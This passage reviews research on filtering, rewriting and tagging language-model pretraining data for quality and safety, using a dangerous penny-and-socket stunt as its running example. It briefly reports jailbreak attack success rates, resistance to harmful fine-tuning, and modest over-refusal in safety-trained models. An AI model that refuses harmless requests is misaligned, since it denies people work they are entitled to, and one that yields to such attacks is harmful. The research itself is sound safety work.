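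In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that after a note appeared, a post got about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than it would have without one. Over the whole life of a post, however, reposts fell by little more than a tenth, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. A child could see a dangerous stunt during the same delay, so bridging can't replace a gate that works immediately.

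The study measured what happens when people see a correction, not whether bridging would choose safer videos or search results. Agreement between groups also doesn't guarantee safety, since people on the left and right may enjoy the same dangerous stunt. To catch a viral hazard, the system would need votes from people likely to recognise the danger, such as parents or emergency doctors, and somebody would have to decide whose votes to include.

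## Filtering and annotating training data

Besides checking an assistant's answers after training, developers can judge content when they choose the training text. They can score each page on what it contains instead of counting its links or votes.

### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

FineWeb-Edu contains educational pages selected from FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens taken from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the developers began by having the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 score 460,000 random pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5.

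Under the instructions given to Llama, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses, a page earns points one at a time. It gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also carries advertisements, another if it partly meets educational standards, and a third if it is appropriate for educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. Only outstanding teaching material gets all five. The developers told Llama to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.

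Having a large model score everything would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu alone would cost about $46 million at the price of Google's Gemini Flash. At that rate, the whole of FineWeb would cost about $530 million. The developers therefore trained a much cheaper classifier to imitate Llama. An existing program turns each page into a list of numbers, *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, that represents its meaning, and the classifier calculates

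*score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*

Training on 410,000 of Llama's scores set *b* and the weights. On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier's choices matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%. Both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages lower this score.

The developers rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of FineWeb. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on the ARC school science questions.

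The classifier learned to predict Llama's ratings of how educational a page is, and style influences its scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewording pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their scores in all 26 subject areas tested. When people used the instructions given to Llama to rate the pages whose scores had changed most, their ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. Those pages were chosen as hard cases, so the usual disagreement is probably smaller.

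### Combining scores and rebalancing topics

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave each page 25 scores, including educational value, readability, depth of reasoning and simple counts such as the number of sentences. To weight the scores, they trained hundreds of tiny models, each on text selected with a different random set of weights. They then fitted a regression to predict a model's error from the score weights, and searched for the weights with the lowest predicted error.

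*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. The researchers trained 512 small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

Both groups then trained models with just over a billion weights on about 30 billion tokens. The table gives average scores out of 100. The groups used different tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

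| How the researchers chose the text | Meta-rater study | WebOrganizer study |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.8 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| 25 scores with equal weights | 44.7 | – |
| 25 scores with learned weights | 47.0 | – |
| Rebalanced topics and formats | – | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier and rebalancing | – | 56.2 |

Learned weights worked much better than equal ones, and the advantage over random selection was still 3.1 points for a model with 7.2 billion parameters. But calculating all the scores took about 1.4 times as much computing as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which is worthwhile only if developers reuse the scores or train larger models.

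Educational value received the largest weight, 5.6%, and writing style received almost none (0.05%). Zhuang and colleagues concluded from this that writing style matters little, but in their own results, selecting pages by writing style alone beat random selection by two points. The writing style score may have received so little weight because other scores already captured most of what it measures.

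Some of the apparent benefit of quality filtering comes from subject matter. Wettig and colleagues matched only FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats, choosing pages at random within each, and obtained 84% of its average gain. The best proportions also depended on the test. The best mix for MMLU had more science, technology and academic writing, while the best mix for HellaSwag had more pages on home and hobbies and more tutorials. A developer aiming for a high HellaSwag score would therefore include more pages of the same kind as step-by-step instructions for the penny stunt.

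### A well-written page about a dangerous stunt

A clear, well-organised page called "Make sparks with a penny" might explain conductors and short circuits, then describe the stunt step by step. Such a page covers an educational topic and introduces school physics concepts, so it could earn at least 3 points and enter FineWeb-Edu. A strict rater might decide that it is not "appropriate for educational use", but the criteria for the first three points do not mention danger. A fire service's three-line notice that explains no physics could easily score 1.

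Adding more quality scores would not solve this. Meta-rater's classifiers assess qualities such as advertising, fluency, expertise and reasoning, and the stunt page would score well on most of them.

The two pages would get very different scores on a separate safety scale. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe), on which instructions for harmful actions score 5. But mild medical advice without professional endorsement scores 2, so a parent's sensible post about what to do after an electric shock could count as slightly unsafe. Like Google's quality ratings, the scale also gives each page the same score for every reader.

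### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

Maini and colleagues scored every page with both a language model and a smaller classifier, and used the worse score to decide what to do with the page. They did this because they considered missing a harmful page a more serious mistake than flagging a harmless one. The language models they tried sometimes flagged harmless pages. One rejected candidate flagged an article about motorised sunglasses for self-harm, and another flagged kindergarten Christmas worksheets as illegal activity.

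Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with lower levels of harm as lessons, podcasts or conversations between a parent and child. Its instructions were to keep the facts, explain why the subject was sensitive and make every sentence safe when read alone. The last requirement addresses Alexa's failure, in which it read only one sentence of a warning. However, rewriting changes only the training text, so an assistant can still find the original page on the web.

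The researchers rewrote the most harmful pages, those scoring 4 or 5, as conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They then turned these conversations into articles they called moral education.

To test the effect, they trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of this text. They taught every model to refuse harmful requests, which worked almost perfectly at first. Then they trained the models on ordinary maths problems and checked how many harmful requests each model now answered. The table also shows average scores on nine standard benchmarks.

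| Training text | Harmful requests answered | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered for safety | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The above and refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The above and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Training only on safe pages made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests. Maini and colleagues argue that the model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but does not test it directly.

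The benchmark averages differ by less than one point, while the rate of harmful answers ranges from 20% to 44%, so a developer who chose training text by benchmark scores alone would have no reason to prefer the safest of these models. However, the model with all the added text did worse than the one trained on unfiltered text on a maths test (4.7% compared with 7.0%) and on trivia (33.3% compared with 35.2%). The paper's introduction reports that the safer models show modest over-refusal, meaning they refuse too many harmless requests, but its section on the subject reports none.

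The last method was tagging. The researchers inserted a marker at random points in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length, so that the model learned to associate the marker with harm. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the other methods, this reduced the rate of harmful answers to about 8%. When the researchers added the marker only after pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

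These tests used deliberately harmful requests. A child who asks for a challenge is not trying to get a dangerous answer, so refusing harmful requests would not necessarily prevent the mistake Alexa made.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The stronger version removed every flagged document. A more selective version used a classifier in the final stage of training to keep the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

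The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, did about as well as guessing on questions about the removed material when the questions did not list possible answers. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also withstood further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could resist. Adding deliberately false documents about the subject did not improve on filtering.

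But when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. An assistant that searches the web could likewise repeat instructions its model had never learned, so it would still need a suitability check when answering.

Removal also works better for information about weapons than for viral stunts. Information about dangerous biology is detailed and appears in relatively few documents. The penny stunt can be explained in one sentence and appears in many warnings, so a filter that removed every page mentioning a penny and a wall socket would also remove the fire marshals' letters.

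A model trained on no material about a hazard may be unable to warn people about it. If it was trained on general material about electricity, it can still infer that touching a coin to live prongs is dangerous, but if a parent asks what the "outlet challenge" is, it cannot infer the answer from the name. This gap in knowledge may also grow as models get larger. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtered models improved more slowly with extra computing in the subject the filter had removed.

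According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered out "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal information before training. They plan to add detection tailored to individual harms, which could in principle distinguish instructions for a stunt from a warning about it.

### The case for keeping more text

Aggressive filtering can also make a model less capable. Leo Gao reported this in 2021 and suspected that Goodhart's law was the cause, since a filter's score is only a stand-in for quality.

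The best amount of filtering depends on how much computing power a developer has. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked pages in two collections and found that keeping only the top 3% worked best for small training runs. For runs of 10²³ calculations, it predicted that keeping the top 10% of one collection and the top 30% of the other would work best. A larger run needs more text, and a model eventually learns less from rereading the best pages than from reading new ones of lower quality.

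In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Stanford researchers Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) conclude that "with enough compute, the best data filter is no data filter". They trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it, going through the text repeatedly. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best on the unfiltered text, and a model of that size even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order.

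The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so training repeated the same pages many times. The experiment therefore shows what happens when good text runs out. Mohri and colleagues predicted that, for the full 240 trillion tokens of the collection they sampled, unfiltered text would beat one common filter at about 10³⁰ calculations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training runs and ten times a forecast for 2030. They still expect filtering to matter when computing is limited.

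The researchers mainly measured how well a model predicted other text, so the result is weak evidence of whether it gives safe advice. They also expect false statements to do harm if the text repeats them often enough. To see how common such errors are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least 12 to 1. But textbooks and lecture notes cover exam subjects such as astronomy, and the ratio could be much worse for a viral myth.

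### Does toxic text make models easier to correct?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, mixed posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, into clean web text. They trained models with a billion weights on the mixture and scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100, before and after applying several corrections.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
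|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal activity as it generates text, pushing it away from a pattern associated with toxicity. The model trained on 4chan data represented toxicity more distinctly, which probably made the pattern easier to suppress without disturbing the rest of the model's activity. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, though weak steering did little damage. The benefit of steering shrank when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data.

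Training on the toxic text also seemed to help the model resist attacks designed to make it answer harmful requests. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 46% for the model trained on clean text. The test used only 200 prompts, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Which findings conflict

The study favouring no filter is compatible with the gains from FineWeb-Edu and Meta-rater. Choosing better pages helps when computing is fixed and modest, but a developer with vastly more computing could use up those pages and benefit from the rest. Neither result shows how to handle dangerous instructions in the data.

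O'Brien's group removed hazardous text and got a safer model, whereas Maini's group trained only on safe text and got a slightly less safe one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the results differ because the groups wanted to prevent different things. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from a small set of documents, so removing them works. A tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on such knowledge, and a model may have to see examples of it to learn to avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both results. Recommending a stunt involves a little knowledge and a tendency to suggest the stunt to the wrong person, so removing the instructions would address only part of the problem.

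Researchers disagree about how easily developers can correct a model that has learned from harmful text. Maini and colleagues argue that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them, and the failed attempts to repair models trained on viral tweets support that view. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on toxic text made toxicity easier to remove. But Li's group tested its models immediately after correcting them, while Maini's group tested its models after further training on maths, which undid much of the correction in the model trained on unfiltered text. Repeating the maths training on Li's corrected models would show whether their improvement lasts.
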